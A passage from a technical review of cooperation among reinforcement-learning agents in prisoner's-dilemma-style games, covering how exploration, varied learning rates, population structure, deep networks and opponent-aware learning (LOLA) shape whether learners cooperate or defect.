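Even at γ = 0.9, a small drop in the benefit, from 5 to 4.6, pushes the tipping point past 50%, and then no amount of exploration would bring every pair to cooperate. The example therefore proves that exploration can remove mutual defection, but it is weak evidence that exploration usually does.

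The environment does not have to collapse completely to sustain cooperation. Geng and colleagues analyse a milder game in which players can still cooperate after the damage, but for a smaller benefit. One defection degrades the environment, and one round of mutual cooperation restores it. Cooperating in both states is stable if

γ > c/(b₊ − b₋)

where b₊ and b₋ are the benefits in the good and the degraded state. With benefits of 5 and 2 and a cost of 1, γ must exceed one third. The learners do not need to remember what their partner did, because the state of the environment tells them whether someone has just defected.

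Cooperating only in the good state is easier to sustain, since it requires γ > c/b₊, or 0.2 in this example. But, like grim trigger, it recovers poorly from exploratory defections. In simulations by Geng and colleagues, ε-greedy learners consistently learned to cooperate in both states when they began by defecting. Mutual defection was also stable for these learners, but sampling errors in their updates let them escape it. In the entropy-regularised game, exploration removes the defecting resting point, so players don't need sampling errors to stop defecting.

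### When a small change in exploration flips the outcome

Resting points can disappear suddenly as exploration changes. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) studies this in Boltzmann Q-learners that follow exact averages. One example is a stag hunt in which two hunters get 3 each if both hunt stag and 1.5 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 2. Hunting stag is better if the partner does so more than 60% of the time.

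If both hunters start out hunting stag and slowly raise their temperature τ, their probability of hunting stag falls gradually to about 82% at τ = 0.36. Just above that temperature, there is no longer a resting point where both mostly hunt stag, and the probability drops to about 2%. Lowering τ back to zero does not restore stag hunting. Both hunters then always hunt hare and earn 1.5 instead of 3.

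Exploration can also do the opposite. Leonardos and Piliouras constructed two games that differ in a single payoff. In both, the players can get 100 each by coordinating on one action or 2 each by coordinating on the other. (The payoff of 100 is an example, and their proof allows any size.)

| Payoff for choosing the better action alone | Tipping point | Outcome after a period of strong exploration |
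|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | Players who were earning 100 end with 2 |
| 1.5 | 33% | Players who were earning 2 end with 100 |

Strong exploration brings both players close to 50%, and when it stops they move to whichever outcome lies on the same side of the tipping point as 50%. In these games, strong exploration by one player can be enough. When the players want to coordinate but disagree about which outcome is best, the result can also depend on when and how much each player explores.

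Exploring less can lead to a worse outcome. In another experiment, Leonardos and Piliouras had two players, each with ten actions, try to maximise a shared score with a highest value of 10. They started the players from 100 different points, raised exploration and then phased it out. In one set of runs, the players reached 10 from every starting point. When one player explored less, they ended at about 9.56 from every starting point, including those close to the best outcome.

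In symmetric games with two actions and two stable outcomes, strong exploration favours cooperation if R + S > T + P, because cooperating then does better against a partner who tosses a coin. Geng and colleagues find that the same condition determines which way sampling noise pushes two Q-learners in a stag hunt, if they share their Q-values and rarely explore. When it holds, the learners move from defection to cooperation more often than the reverse. Smaller batches speed up moves in both directions.

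A prisoner's dilemma can never meet this condition, because T is greater than R and P is greater than S. In that game, the averaged model of memoryless Boltzmann learners also has only one resting point, so exploration causes no sudden jumps. Memory and changing environments can create a second stable outcome, and the pair's behavior then depends on past as well as current exploration. For example, in the game with the fragile environment, raising η from 0.5 to 1.5 and lowering it again would permanently move a defecting pair to cooperation at γ = 0.9, but a cooperating pair to defection at γ = 0.5.

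### Deep Q-learners that share one network

Exploration had the opposite effect in a much larger system. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four nearest neighbours. The agents used deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network. All 900 shared one network, so each agent's experience changed the behaviour of all the others.

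The network's inputs were the last moves of the agent and its four neighbours. The payoffs were R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + d and S = −d, where d ranged from 0.10 to 0.40. This is a donation game with cost d and benefit 1 + d, so a larger d lowers the benefit relative to the cost and makes cooperating less attractive.

The agents chose actions by the Boltzmann rule while the temperature τ fell steadily over 95,000 training steps. Weng and Lee measured exploration as the average temperature over the first half of training. After training, they switched off learning, set τ to 0.1 and recorded how often the agents cooperated over another 5,000 steps. They ran every setting 30 times.

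Cooperation declined steadily as exploration during training increased. At d = 0.25, it was relatively high up to an average temperature of about 0.2, then fell to a low level. The largest d at which agents cooperated in at least 55% of choices also fell with more exploration. Every population was tested at the same low temperature, so the difference came from what the network had learned, not from random moves during the test.

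The pattern held for populations of up to 2,500 agents. Changing the size of the network, the discount factor, the optimiser or the amount of stored experience shifted the level of cooperation but did not prevent the decline. The learned values also stayed within bounds, so a failure to train does not explain the decline.

### Whether the shared network is the cause

Weng and Lee attribute the decline to the network's internal representations. Each agent's exploration disturbs its neighbours, and all the resulting experience goes into the same network. In their view, the network can't fit these conflicting signals, so it stops distinguishing situations that call for cooperation from those that call for defection.

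At low exploration, the network's hidden activity differed somewhat between agents about to cooperate and agents about to defect. This separation broke down at high exploration, and the average gap between the Q-values of the two actions shrank towards zero.

An accurate network could produce both the small gap and the low cooperation, so a small gap alone does not indicate a damaged representation. When neighbours act almost at random, an agent's move has little influence on what they do later, so the correct gap is just the one-round gain from defecting, which is 0.25 at d = 0.25. That would look close to zero next to the value of constant mutual cooperation, which is 100 with γ = 0.99. At the test temperature of 0.1, however, a gap of 0.25 would still make agents defect 92% of the time.

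The stored experience was also more recent than the explanation might imply. The memory held 90,000 experiences, and 900 agents would fill it in 100 steps, during which the temperature barely changes. All the agents shared the same network and temperature, so they were at the same stage of learning. But their local situations differed, and a single network might still have handled those differences poorly.

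To test their explanation, Weng and Lee randomly divided the agents into ten groups of 90 and gave each group its own network. Under heavy exploration, the range of payoffs that supported cooperation partly recovered. But the grouped agents cooperated much less overall, so they had to lower their criterion for cooperation from 55% to 15%. The test shows that sharing a network changes how agents respond to exploration, but not that less sharing makes them more cooperative.

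Giving the network more information had a clearer effect. When its input included both the current temperature and a rough measure of training progress, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased, but rose slightly. Adding only the temperature helped at low and moderate exploration but reduced cooperation at high exploration. Adding only training progress helped within a narrow range. These results support the idea that agents need to know whether a neighbour's defection is likely to be exploration. It is unclear why both signals were needed, since the temperature fell on a fixed schedule and each signal can largely be inferred from the other.

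Weng and Lee also repeated the test with what they call greedy agents, which always take the action they rate best, and again found less cooperation after heavier exploration. This result is hard to interpret because they report setting the test temperature to 1, which under their own choice rule makes behaviour more random than the usual 0.1.

Other experiments suggest that exploration can do harm without a shared network, and that sharing a network does not always lead to harm. In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) simulated 40,000 agents on a grid, each with its own Q-table. Cooperation was still most vulnerable at intermediate exploration rates. Some of the recovery at higher rates may come from random moves, since agents that always explore cooperate half the time. The result is not a direct test of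 the shared-network system, because these agents knew only their own last move and their rewards could include their reputation.

Li and colleagues also found that agents cooperated more when those with better reputations than their neighbours explored less and those with worse reputations explored more, compared with a uniform exploration rate. With a baseline rate of 10% and their strongest adjustment, an agent whose reputation is higher by half the scale explores about 3% of the time, while one whose reputation is lower by the same amount explores about 29% of the time. Agents with good reputations defected by accident less often, and agents with bad ones had more chances to rebuild them by cooperating.

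In a public goods game, more exploration helped agents with a shared network to cooperate. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPPO-LCR*, trained 40,000 agents to choose whether to contribute to groups of five. One network chose actions for all the agents, and another estimated values from the state of the whole grid. The game multiplied each contribution by a factor r and divided the result equally among the group, so when r was below 5, an agent got back less from its own contribution than it put in. With an entropy weight of 0.001, every run with r below 5 ended in full defection. With weights above 0.01, which encourage more exploration, some cooperation appeared in that range.

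The effect reversed when r was above 5, where contributing is in each agent's own interest. Higher entropy weights slowed the move to full cooperation because agents kept choosing at random. Yang and colleagues describe entropy as a kind of mutation that weakens whichever outcome the population has reached. Below r = 5, some of the extra cooperation may have come from random choice rather than a learned preference for contributing.

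Heavy early exploration doesn't always prevent cooperation between learners that share a network either. Bertrand and colleagues had one deep Q-learner play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against itself. They started it with completely random choices, then reduced exploration to a low level. They report behaviour similar to that of their tabular learners, which can move from mutual defection to win-stay, lose-shift.

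### What could account for the conflict

Similar amounts of exploration can have opposite effects in the game with the fragile environment and the grid at d = 0.25. In both, the benefit of cooperation is five times its cost, and the learners care strongly about the future. In the grid, cooperation began to fall once the average temperature passed about 0.8 times the cost. In the fragile environment, exploration guarantees cooperation at an entropy weight between about 0.9 and 2 times the cost. These amounts are scaled by the cost, so differences in the size of the payoffs do not explain the opposite effects. The comparison is rough, however, because the temperature in the grid fell during training.

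The most important difference is probably what happens after a defection. The environment's penalty is part of the rules, so exploration cannot remove it. On the grid, defection has lasting consequences only if neighbours learn to respond to it. An agent's move is one of five inputs to each neighbour's decision, and heavy exploration makes the other four inputs and the neighbour's choice less predictable. Agents then have little evidence that cooperating now will bring cooperation later. Even for two players with accurate value estimates, win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium if they explore too often.

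The two environments also differ in how much agents cooperate when they explore little. In the fragile environment, many such pairs end in mutual defection, so there is room for more exploration to help. Agents on the grid already cooperate at a high rate with little exploration, and exploring more mainly risks reducing that cooperation. The results don't actually conflict on this point, because very high exploration also destroys cooperation in the fragile environment.

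Some of the cooperation on the grid may also have depended on the agents' poor estimates, as it can for memoryless ε-greedy learners that explore too little. If so, more exploration reduced cooperation partly by correcting those estimates. Researchers could test this by switching one trained agent to defection, keeping the others' strategies fixed, and checking whether it earned more.

Weng and Lee argue that a simple shift between equilibria can't explain their results, because cooperation fell even when they kept the payoffs fixed. But Leonardos and Piliouras show that exploration alone can cause such a shift, which can persist after exploration ends. Training that starts at a high exploration temperature might therefore lead the population to defection even if its network represents every situation correctly.

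Two experiments could separate these explanations. The first would give each of the 900 agents its own network and change nothing else, to test how much of the harm comes from sharing. The second would keep the shared network but add an environment that is damaged whenever any agent in the neighbourhood defects. This would test whether exploration does less harm when the agents do not have to enforce cooperation themselves.

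## Cooperation in populations of learners

Two learners can lose a strategy once both move away from it. In a large population, a few agents can keep a strategy that the rest have abandoned, and the others can return to it later because they still meet those few. Selfish learners that end up defecting when only two of them learn together can therefore come to cooperate in a large population, if enough of their initial variety of strategies survives the early drift to defection.

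### Reciprocity and forgiveness

In the main experiment by Wolfe and Plotkin, 2,500 agents play a repeated donation game in which a cooperator loses c = 0.5 and its partner gains b = 1. Each agent's strategy consists of two probabilities: the chance that it cooperates after its partner has cooperated (reciprocity, p) and the chance that it cooperates after its partner has defected (forgiveness, q).

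| Strategy | Reciprocity p | Forgiveness q | p − q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always-cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, in this game | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The difference p − q measures how much an agent's cooperation depends on what its partner does. Suppose an agent cooperates in a share x of all rounds, and its partner has reciprocity p and forgiveness q. The partner then cooperates in a share q + (p − q)x, so the agent's average payoff is

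b[q + (p − q)x] − cx = bq + [b(p − q) − c]x

This rises with x only if the partner's p − q exceeds c/b, which is 0.5 here. Against a partner with p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, an agent that cooperates in an extra 10% of rounds loses 0.05 per round and gains 0.07. Against a more forgiving partner with p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, it still loses 0.05 but gains only 0.03, because this partner cooperates more often but its cooperation depends less on what the agent does.

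The agents learn by gradient ascent, adjusting p and q to raise their average payoff against the whole population. They all update simultaneously using exact averages, so learning is deterministic after the start. Payoffs are averaged over infinitely long games, so the agents value future rewards as much as immediate ones, but they don't account for one another's learning.

Wolfe and Plotkin drew the starting strategies at random and kept both probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999, which works like a small rate of slips. They compared a population in which every agent had a learning rate of α = 0.2 with one in which learning rates were spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average.

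### How slow learners preserve reciprocity

At the start, p − q averages zero across the population, so every agent gains by cooperating less and lowers both p and q. Fast learners reach minimum forgiveness first, and many become nearly constant defectors.

The faster learners' defection changes what the slower agents learn. An agent's reciprocity matters only after its partner has cooperated, so playing a constant defector barely changes it. Against a population of constant defectors, forgiveness would fall 999 times as fast as reciprocity. An agent with α = 0.01 and q = 0.5 would lose its forgiveness in about 100 steps, while its reciprocity would fall by only 0.0005. Slow learners that began with high reciprocity therefore keep most of it. With equal learning rates, no agent learns slowly enough to keep its reciprocity through the early period when reciprocity and forgiveness fall together.

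Both populations reach a point where every agent has minimum forgiveness. The equal-rate population then has the higher average reciprocity, but the most reciprocal agents are in the population with varied rates. A few such agents can have a large effect because two reciprocal players return each other's cooperation over many rounds. By Wolfe and Plotkin's formula, for an agent with p − q = 0.9, one partner like itself outweighs 42 constant defectors in determining whether the agent raises p. For a constant defector, the same partner outweighs only 1.5 constant defectors. The most reciprocal agents can therefore start becoming more reciprocal while defectors still have no incentive to change.

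In the population with equal learning rates, reciprocity then falls until every agent always defects. With varied rates, agents instead converge near tit-for-tat over thousands of steps. Around step 4,600 they begin to raise their forgiveness, because forgiving a reciprocal partner restores cooperation after an accidental defection. Fast learners lead this shift, as they did the earlier shift away from cooperation. By step 5,800 every agent has the maximum reciprocity of 0.999, and forgiveness averages 0.41.

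Forgiveness stops rising near 0.5 because above that level p − q falls below c/b, and partners gain by defecting more. The result is generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. Two agents using it each earn 0.499 per round, compared with 0.4995 for two that always cooperate and 0.0005 for two that always defect.

Wolfe and Plotkin also changed the learning rates once all agents had reached minimum forgiveness. The population that had learned at varied rates still reached generous tit-for-tat after all its agents switched to the same, sufficiently low rate, while the population that had learned at equal rates still ended in defection after its agents switched to varied rates. So in these runs, variation in learning rates mattered because of what it preserved during the collapse.

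### What the two theorems prove

The first theorem concerns populations in which every agent has minimum forgiveness. It gives one condition for each outcome, and both conditions apply to any mix of learning rates.

- If partners with p − q below c/b outweigh the others even when the reciprocal ones get the greatest weight they could have for any agent, the whole population converges to always-defect.
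- If a constant defector would gain by becoming more reciprocal, so would everyone else, and the population converges to tit-for-tat. This half of the theorem assumes that forgiveness stays at its minimum, although in the full model it eventually rises.

Neither population met either condition when it first reached minimum forgiveness. The equal-rate population met the condition for defection by step 1,900. The varied population became more forgiving before it met the condition for tit-for-tat. The theorem therefore guarantees the final stage of the collapse into defection, but the evidence that varied learning rates lead to cooperation comes from simulations.

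The second theorem concerns populations in which every agent has maximum reciprocity. It shows that some agent would gain by changing its forgiveness unless everyone plays generous tit-for-tat. An agent facing this strategy earns the same whatever it does, because p − q equals c/b exactly.

That indifference makes the resting point fragile, and the population approaches it slowly. After 25,000 steps, one of the 2,500 agents was still exploiting the others, cooperating after only 68% of their cooperative moves. In a smaller simulation based on the same population, 10 billion further updates brought the agents close to generous tit-for-tat but not exactly to it. Populations that copy successful strategies can keep changing. Wolfe and Plotkin cite earlier models in which always-defect, tit-for-tat and always-cooperate spread by imitation with rare mutations, and the population cycled between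 cooperation and defection indefinitely.

### Shocks, population size and noise

Wolfe and Plotkin prove that once a population with equal learning rates reaches generous tit-for-tat, it cannot recover from even a tiny shared increase in forgiveness, provided its learning steps are not too large. If everyone's q rises by one millionth, every agent faces partners whose p − q is slightly below c/b, so all of them lower p and q together and cooperation collapses. If learning rates vary, the agents stop being identical after one step, and the slow learners again preserve enough reciprocity for cooperation to recover.

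To test less uniform shocks, Wolfe and Plotkin ran 500 populations of 250 agents under each kind of learning. They moved a random share of the agents a short distance from generous tit-for-tat, each in its own direction. Every agent in every population regained maximum reciprocity with varied rates, but none did with equal rates.

The main experiment used a benefit only twice the cost. When Wolfe and Plotkin varied this ratio, cooperation was more common at higher ratios, and greater variation in learning rates allowed it at lower ones. Some ratios were too low for any amount of variation to help. In populations of 10, the outcome often depended on chance. In populations of 1,000, a sharp boundary separated settings that led to cooperation from those that led to defection, because a large random sample of starting strategies varies little from run to run. A larger population thus makes the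 outcome more predictable, but this helps cooperation only in settings that favour it.

Noise can also produce cooperation when all agents learn at the same rate. When Wolfe and Plotkin added a small random shock to every update in such a population, it also settled near generous tit-for-tat, whether the shocks had a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.05. The shocks presumably recreate some of the reciprocal strategies that the collapse destroys, whereas slow learning preserves those that already exist.

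Most isolated pairs stopped cooperating despite the noise. Of 1,000 pairs, 98.9% were cooperating less than 5% of the time by step 1,240, and the rest stayed near full cooperation. In a population, a few agents may drift to high reciprocity and influence the others, while in a pair both agents would have to drift there at about the same time. However, the pair test used shocks with a standard deviation of only 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.02. Testing pairs with the same noise and learning rate as the population would give a cleaner comparison.

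### Why Q-learning pairs are hard to compare

Pairs of Q-learners can do much better, partly because of sampling errors, but they choose from a different set of strategies. After a partner defects, Wolfe and Plotkin's agents cooperate with the same probability, q, whether they themselves cooperated or defected, so they cannot learn win-stay, lose-shift.

An ε-greedy Q-learner has the opposite limitation. It prefers one move in each state, so it cannot forgive half of all defections as generous tit-for-tat does. Apart from exploration, the only strategies that both kinds of learner can use are always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and the reverse of tit-for-tat. Of these, only always-defect generally lasts between two identical Q-learners. The failure of Wolfe and Plotkin's pairs is therefore weak evidence about pairs that can use win-stay, lose-shift.

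In a closer comparison, Geng and colleagues had agents use actor-critic learning to choose among 100 strategies, each with its own p and q, in a game where the benefit was five times the cost. The population moved from always-defect through tit-for-tat to generous tit-for-tat, much as Wolfe and Plotkin's did, although all agents followed the same learning rule. Each agent kept a probability for every strategy, so variety could persist within agents as well as between them. The population kept cycling among generous tit-for-tat, always-cooperate and the reverse of tit-for-tat, while cooperation stayed close to 100%.

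### Learning from one partner at a time

Agents can respond to one partner at a time instead of the whole population. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, compared 1,000 gradient learners in fixed pairs with 1,000 that changed partners at random before every update. All agents updated at each step, but each responded only to its current partner. All used the same small learning rate, 0.001, and played the standard game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for about 10,000 rounds per encounter.

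In fixed pairs, the average payoff ended slightly above 1, the payoff for mutual defection. With changing partners, it first fell and then rose to 3, so the entire population had learned to cooperate. The agents could respond to their own last move as well as their partner's, so the fixed pairs could have used win-stay, lose-shift. But as an earlier section showed, that strategy is not an equilibrium with these payoffs if players discount the future at all, so this test does not favour it.

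McAvoy and colleagues attribute the recovery to a similar group of agents. Most agents move towards always-defect at first, but some remain close to tit-for-tat. Agents that meet this second group learn to cooperate more, and cooperation spreads as such encounters become more common. If every agent had started at always-defect, changing partners would have made no difference.

It is less clear why this population cooperated without varied learning rates, when Wolfe and Plotkin's equal-rate population did not. Chance differences in whom each agent meets do not seem essential. McAvoy and colleagues also solved an infinite-population version with p and q strategies, which removes those differences because agents follow the average change over all possible partners. Payoffs recovered in almost the same way.

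The payoffs may partly explain this. In the standard game, an agent that nearly always defects loses about 1 point by cooperating once more, and gains about 4 when its partner does. Cooperating more therefore raises its score if the partner's p − q exceeds about one quarter, compared with one half in Wolfe and Plotkin's game. The learning steps were also much smaller. Running both models with the same payoffs and step sizes would show how much the outcome depends on meeting partners one at a time.

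Changing partners can also make learners worse off. McAvoy and colleagues tested a game in which two players do best by taking different roles, though both prefer the same one. Fixed pairs quickly settled who would take which role and came close to the best average payoff. Populations with changing partners did not, because an agent that had settled into one role kept meeting partners that had settled into the same one. But large groups did learn to take turns defecting in a prisoner's dilemma where doing so earned more than mutual cooperation.

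### How much learners must care about the future

Gradient learners in these models value later rounds almost as much as the present one. Q-learners can have any discount factor γ, and Geng and colleagues derive how high γ must be for cooperation to last in several kinds of population.

In one population, strangers earn a good reputation by cooperating and a bad one by defecting. Agents can sustain a strategy of cooperating only with partners who have a good reputation if γ times the chance of seeing a partner's reputation exceeds c/b. With a benefit five times the cost and a 90% chance of seeing reputations, γ must exceed 0.22. In simulations with 100 agents, Q-learners that started out defecting learned this strategy. The rules already made them defect against anyone with a bad reputation, so they had less to learn.

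Geng and colleagues also placed agents in a network of overlapping groups. In each group of k agents, a contribution costs 1. The game multiplies it by 2.8 if the group's environment is prosperous or by 1.2 if it is degraded, then splits the result equally among the members. The chance of degradation equals the share of members who defect, and the environment can recover only if everyone contributes.

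In a prosperous group of four, a contributor gets back 0.7 of its contribution, so defecting saves it 0.3. But defecting also adds a one-in-four chance of a degraded round, which costs each member 1.6 if everyone otherwise keeps contributing. The expected loss is 0.4γ, which exceeds 0.3 only if γ is above 0.75. The same calculation for both states of the environment gives these limits:

| Group size | Discount factor needed for cooperation to last |
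|---|---|
| 3 | Above 0.375 |
| 4 | Above 0.75 |
| 5 or more | None is high enough |

Larger groups need more patience to sustain cooperation because each member has less influence on the shared environment, and beyond a certain size no amount of patience is enough. Mutual defection also remains stable at every discount factor γ, so patience can make cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee that agents will learn it.

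The simulations used 105 agents, 100 runs and batches of 64. The agents started out preferring defection, and their exploration rate fell from 100% to 1%. Groups of three learned to cooperate, and cooperation became less common in larger groups, which supports the predicted effect of group size. The runs do not test the limits on patience, because every agent had γ = 0.999.

Agents in groups of three also learned to cooperate sooner if they belonged to fewer groups. Geng and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise, because an agent in fewer groups averages over less experience in each update, and the noisier updates make it easier to escape defection. Sparse networks also help in models of imitation, but there it is because cooperators can cluster and mostly meet each other. Giving agents the same number of samples regardless of how many groups they belong to would test the noise explanation.

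### How many neighbours to watch

On a grid, the number of neighbours affects both how much an agent can observe and how much it has to learn. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, gave 2,500 Q-learners between 1 and 12 neighbours each. Each agent saw how many of its neighbours had just cooperated, then chose one move to play against all of them. Cooperation gave a benefit eleven times its cost, and agents had two million rounds to learn.

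Cooperation was highest when agents had about three neighbours, but even then it was moderate. Spells of cooperation lasted about 6 rounds and spells of defection about 15. Agents with one neighbour almost always defected. Agents with 12 neighbours kept switching and typically returned to defection after one cooperative round.

Ku and colleagues explain the decline by the number of situations an agent has to learn about. An agent with 12 neighbours needs 26 Q-values, compared with 8 for an agent with three, and some situations hardly ever occur. A higher learning rate increased cooperation in large neighbourhoods but reduced it in small ones, which supports this explanation. The result also suggests that fast forgetting helps when experience is scarce but reduces cooperation when experience is plentiful.

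The low cooperation with one neighbour may have less to do with information than with whether that neighbour can respond to the agent's moves. Each agent appears to have picked its neighbours independently. If so, when an agent picked one of the four nearest, the chance that this neighbour had also picked it, and so could respond, was only one in four. With three neighbours, the chance is three in four. Ku and colleagues also found a peak, at four neighbours, on networks where links normally run both ways, so this problem probably does not explain the whole pattern. These agents also ignored their own last move, so they could not play win-stay, lose-shift.

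Patience again strongly affected cooperation. At γ = 0.7 or below, learners almost never cooperated with any number of neighbours, even though the benefit was much larger than the cost.

On networks where a few agents have very many neighbours, those hubs nearly always defected, and agents with few neighbours cooperated more. Models of imitation predict the reverse, that hubs cooperate and others copy them. People seem to learn by both reinforcement and imitation. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which imitation accounted for about 62% of strategic choices. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025) also raises the possibility that uneven networks lead people to learn in different ways, which could produce the sort of variation that Wolfe and Plotkin assumed.

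### Empty sites and movement

Leaving parts of a grid empty can raise the cooperation rate without any agent learning to cooperate. Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025), in *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, studied Q-learners on a grid of 10,000 sites, where each agent knew only its own last move and its payoff. Agents cooperated more on emptier grids. But an agent with no neighbours earns nothing from either move and chooses at random. When only 10% of sites are occupied, about 66% of agents have no neighbours, and their random choices push the overall cooperation rate towards one half. At 50% occupancy, only about 6% of agents are isolated, so this effect is much weaker.

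In a second experiment, Mangold and colleagues let agents choose between copying their most successful neighbour and trying to move to an empty site. Cooperation disappeared at almost all densities and speeds of movement. It survived mainly when attempts to move rarely succeeded and about 59% of sites were occupied, roughly the density at which occupied sites first connect across the whole grid. Slow-moving agents could then form cooperative clusters. When movement was easy, defectors entered the clusters and earned high payoffs, so neighbouring cooperators copied them.

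Adding a third option, to stay put and keep the same strategy, restored cooperation in some conditions where it had vanished. Agents that chose this option formed a barrier around cooperative agents that were still copying, so fewer of these copiers came into contact with successful defectors. The staying agents helped much as Wolfe and Plotkin's slow learners did, by holding on to cooperation while others quickly abandoned it. However, the agents learned only when to copy, move or stay, and cooperation itself spread by imitation.

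## Deep reinforcement learning and learners that anticipate each other

Most of the learners described so far stored only a small table or a few probabilities and treated their partners' behaviour as fixed. More capable learners do not reliably cooperate more. A larger network helps an agent learn whichever behaviour is harder to learn, which may be defection. Anticipating how their own behaviour will change what their partners learn helps learners cooperate, but two learners that look too far ahead can end up trying to exploit each other.

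### When cooperating takes many moves

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is a single move, whereas in a sequential social dilemma, agents move around a simulated world and cooperate or defect through a whole course of action. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced this idea with two games in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). To check that a game was a dilemma, they paired agents that had learned cooperative or defecting behaviour and used their average rewards to estimate the payoffs T, R, P and S.

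In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, which grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. Hits earn no points, but removing the rival leaves the apples to the shooter. Each agent trained its own deep Q-network, whereas the 900 agents in Weng and Lee's experiment shared one. After 40 million steps, agents rarely fired where apples were plentiful, and fired more often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for longer.

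In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and earn more for a capture if both are close by. They hunted together more often when this bonus was larger.

Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. Both games can produce prisoner's dilemma payoffs, so one could not have predicted the difference from a payoff table alone.

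Unexpectedly, more patient agents, those with a higher discount factor γ, defected more in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later. Patience makes later punishment matter more, but it also makes an agent more willing to spend time on an attack.

Random exploration is much less useful when cooperation takes many steps. Agents in these games had eight actions. Suppose cooperating takes five particular actions in a row, none of which the agent rates best. At ε = 0.1, the agent picks each with probability 0.0125, so it completes the sequence about once in 3.3 billion attempts. Even an agent that always chooses at random completes it only once in about 33,000 attempts, and two such agents both complete it once in about a billion. In the game where agents can only cooperate or defect, two defectors with ε = 0.1 both try cooperation about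 once in 400 rounds.

These figures overstate the difficulty if many different sequences work or if part of a sequence already brings a reward. But they show why Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, say agents need to coordinate their exploration instead of each adding its own random noise. The same difficulty can protect cooperation where defection is harder to learn, as in Gathering.

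### Why learners with memory still defect

Many deep learning agents use policy gradients, a form of the gradient ascent described earlier. Even when they remember the previous round, they often fail to learn reciprocity.

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of these learners with exact gradients and γ = 0.96. Adding 3 to every payoff in the paper gives T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0 without changing the gradients. On this scale, the learners averaged 1.02 per round over 50 runs, almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection.

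Like Wolfe and Plotkin's agents, these learners at first respond too little to each other's moves, on average, for cooperation to earn a higher reward than defection, so both learn to defect before either learns to reward cooperation. Each learner's gradient includes the effect of its strategy on the partner's later moves, but not on the partner's later learning. The gradient therefore doesn't push a learner to start rewarding cooperation if the only benefit is that its partner will learn to cooperate.

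The payoffs add to the difficulty. The benefit in this donation game is only twice the cost, so by the condition derived earlier, win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium for any γ below 1.

### The LOLA update

Foerster and colleagues proposed LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"), a method that adds the missing effect. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the learner's and the partner's strategies, V₁ and V₂ their expected total rewards, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ the slopes with respect to θ₁ and θ₂.

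1. An ordinary learner moves θ₁ by α∇₁V₁, treating θ₂ as fixed.
2. A LOLA learner first predicts its partner's next update, assuming that the partner is an ordinary learner with learning rate α₂: Δθ₂ = α₂∇₂V₂.
3. It then tries to raise its reward after that update, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For a small update, this is approximately V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁.
4. The partner's update depends on V₂, which depends on θ₁, so the learner can influence it. Including this influence gives

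θ₁ ← θ₁ + α[∇₁V₁ + α₂(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂]

In the added term, ∇₂V₁ shows which changes in the partner's strategy would benefit the learner, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ shows how the learner's strategy affects the direction in which the partner learns. Researchers call this influence opponent shaping, even when the "opponent" might cooperate.

A donation game with b = 2, c = 1 and no discounting illustrates what the added term does. The learner has a reciprocity p and a forgiveness q, as in Wolfe and Plotkin's model. The partner has no memory and cooperates with probability x, so it learns to cooperate more only if p − q exceeds c/b, which is one half here.

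If p, q and x all start at 0.5, an ordinary learner has a slope of −0.5 for both p and q, so it lowers both. With α₂ = 0.2, LOLA's extra term adds 0.8 to the slope for p and subtracts 0.8 from the slope for q. The LOLA learner therefore becomes more willing to return cooperation and much less willing to forgive defection.

If both players have a learning rate of 0.2, the partner's cooperation first falls to 23%, then reaches 95% after ten updates. By then the learner returns only about 60% of that cooperation and earns 1.32 per round, while the partner earns 0.19. If the partner faced an ordinary learner instead, it would stop cooperating after three updates.

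### How LOLA performed

In experiments by Foerster and colleagues, two LOLA learners did much better than two ordinary ones. The LOLA learners learned tit-for-tat in 81% of cases and earned an average of 1.94 per round. When they had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, these figures fell to 66% and 1.83.

A separate test compared what each learner earned against each type of partner. The table gives the row player's payoff first, again with 3 added.

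| | Ordinary partner | LOLA partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary learner** | 1.01, 1.01 | 1.46, 1.72 |
| **LOLA learner** | 1.72, 1.46 | 1.96, 1.96 |

A player does better by using LOLA whichever method its partner uses, and the pair does best if both use it. Individual and joint interests therefore align, unlike in the earlier example of learners that could not tell two games apart.

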